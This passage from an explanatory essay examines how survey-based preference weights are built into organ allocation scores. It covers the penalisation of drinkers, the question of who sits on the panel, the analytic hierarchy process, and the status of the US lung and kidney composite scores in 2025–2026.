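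Exact weights also matter when a program adds the moral score to something else, such as urgency or distance, or accepts fewer transplants to raise the total score. The simulation therefore suggests that rough weights are adequate for coarse tie-breaks between a few kinds of patient, but it doesn't justify using them elsewhere.

### When the public penalises drinkers

In the simulated exchange, patients who drank heavily before their diagnosis had a lower chance of a transplant because survey participants gave them lower priority. Many people would object that a hospital should not punish a patient for past behaviour, whatever the public thinks.

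Freedman and colleagues accept that people's judgments can contain biases, such as racial ones, that those people themselves consider improper. To limit this, they show participants only features that most people consider morally relevant. If no description mentions race, the program can't directly learn to favour one race, though they acknowledge that subtler bias may remain.

Asking people which features are acceptable would not exclude drinking, because far more participants in their first survey wanted health-related behaviour to count than wanted it ignored. Criminal records would have passed the same test. This remedy can't screen out a prejudice that people are willing to state openly.

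Noothigattu and colleagues have a better answer. They would apply legal and ethical principles first and consult the combined preferences only when those principles leave a choice open. A rule against penalising past conduct would then exclude drinking as a factor before anyone fitted a weight to it. They describe this as an extension still to be developed, and somebody would still have to choose the principles. Freedman similarly suggests that experts should be able to correct or moderate the results.

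Participants may penalize drinking partly because they believe the new kidney will fail sooner. In that case, the program should use a medical estimate of survival, which will be more accurate than a participant's guess. Researchers could test this by repeating the survey and showing each patient's expected survival. If participants still penalized the heavy drinker, they would probably be blaming the patient, and the case for excluding drinking as a feature would be stronger.

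### Asking the people involved

Critics often object that the participants in these surveys are unrepresentative. The kidney participants were workers on an online platform, and the Moral Machine's visitors chose to answer its accident dilemmas. Both groups of researchers reply that they were testing a method, which anyone could repeat with a better sample. Freedman adds that the online workers were probably no more divided than the American public, so a better sample would not eliminate the disagreement.

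Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used a different kind of sample in their work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food. For each donation, an algorithm had to choose among hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. The participants were a few dozen people affected by its choices, including donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and the charity's employees.

Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, present it as an application of their voting method. They report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and that the individual models predicted participants' choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Participants also appeared to think carefully about their answers.

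This addresses the complaints about careless and uninformed participants, but it raises a new complaint about who gets a place on the panel and how many places each group gets. If drivers outnumber recipients, a majority vote may favour short trips over feeding hungry neighbourhoods. Freedman and colleagues note that it isn't obvious whom to include when allocating kidneys. Surgeons know more about prognosis than the public does, but medical training doesn't seem to help in judging how much a patient's small children should count.

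### How the US network turned answers into weights

The American transplant network ran its pairwise exercises to help design the composite scores it wanted to use instead of rules that sort patients into classes. A committee for each organ chose the attributes in line with federal law, and participants only judged how much each attribute should count. None of the kidney attributes penalises a patient's past conduct, though one gives priority to people who once donated an organ. At least one participant wanted past conduct to count for more, and asked in a comment that Larkin reproduces whether an urgent patient's own behaviour had contributed to the urgency.

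The exercises used the *analytic hierarchy process*, a method that treats each rating as a ratio. Suppose a participant rates urgency as twice as important as survival after the transplant and 6 times as important as a short journey for the organ, and rates survival as 3 times as important as the journey. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, or 60%, 30% and 10%. Real ratings are rarely this consistent, so the method looks for the weights that fit them most closely.

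With this method, people say directly how much more one attribute matters than another, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a weight from how consistently they choose. But the scale stops at 9. If there are six attributes and a participant thinks one should have no weight, the strongest consistent ratings against it still leave it with about 2% of the total.

The prioritization exercise for the lung score had 196 participants (Alcorn, 2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*). Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a group made up mostly of transplant recipients and their relatives. Participants spent an average of about eight minutes on the exercise. In the kidney exercise two years later, only 10% of participants were patients.

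Both reports show the results twice, once with every participant counted equally and once with every group counted equally. The first version mostly reflects the hospital professionals, while the second can give a few people too much influence. In the kidney exercise, the general public and other groups amounted to only about four people, and counting groups equally gave each of them about 65 times the influence of a hospital professional.

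The choice matters because the groups disagreed. In the lung exercise, professionals from organ recovery organisations ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. When participants divided the weight between only urgency and survival, the general public gave survival 64% and hospital professionals gave it 44%.

The lung committee also did the exercise itself. The table shows its final results, from OPTN (2021), beside the community's, with each group counted equally. (The published community figures add up to only 98%.)

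| Attribute | Community | Lung committee |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (urgency) | 18% | 29% |
| Survival after the transplant | 19% | 13% |
| Being biologically hard to match | 18% | 17% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 31% |
| Having been a living donor | 11% | 4% |
| Efficient placement, such as a short journey | 10% | 6% |

The committee compared the two sets of weights with an estimate of the existing policy's priorities. It then began going through the attributes pair by pair (OPTN, 2020). The existing policy seemed to give proximity 81% of the weight, but this figure came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn reports that it was far lower for realistic distances.

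The committee then asked for simulations of four sets of weights. The first was almost identical to its own results. The second gave urgency and survival equal weight, closer to what the community wanted, and the other two raised either placement efficiency or biology to 40%. The answers to the pairwise questions were therefore only one input to a committee that had its own priorities and could see the likely effects of each option. This makes the staff's warning not to read the exercise as an opinion survey a fair reply to the complaint about the sample, as long as nobody later defends the weights as what the public wanted.

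### Where the scores stand in 2026

The network's Board approved the lung score unanimously in December 2021, and the score took effect on March 9, 2023, according to OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*.

The kidney score got as far as simulation. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) describes a second round of tests, after the first had compared several sets of weights. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports that a new program then cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. This let the committee compare thousands of policies and search for the ones that best met several goals at once. This shifted the work from asking which attribute matters more to asking which results people want, as Zilberstein and colleagues recommend for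 heart allocation.

Several Board members objected to HRSA's pause of July 2025. HRSA told them that the end of the pause would depend on progress on out-of-order allocation, not on a set date, according to OPTN (2025). OPTN (2026) reports that the group working on that problem was only moving from assessment to planning its recommendations in March 2026. The weights from the kidney exercise have therefore not been used to allocate any kidneys under a composite score.

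The lung score is in use, but its weights have changed. On November 20, 2025, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise placement efficiency from 10% to 15% of the points and shrink every other attribute in proportion. The change was meant to reduce out-of-order allocation, so it didn't come from new evidence about anyone's moral priorities. The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that time, but it endorsed this version 9 to 0, with three abstentions, in case the Board decided to act immediately (OPTN, 2025). In the committee's earlier simulations, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

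Changing the weight on efficiency by a few percentage points can change who gets an organ. Suppose a nearby patient earns all of the efficiency points and half of the rest, while a distant patient earns a fifth of the efficiency points and 60% of the rest. With efficiency at 10%, the distant patient leads by 56 points to 55. At 15%, the nearby patient leads by 57.5 to 54. RT Magazine reports that researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the real change and found it affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. Patients who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, were among those who could lose priority.

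The change took effect in May 2026 and, under the Board's resolution, expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. Public comments collected in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2026) include strong opposition from patients and professionals.
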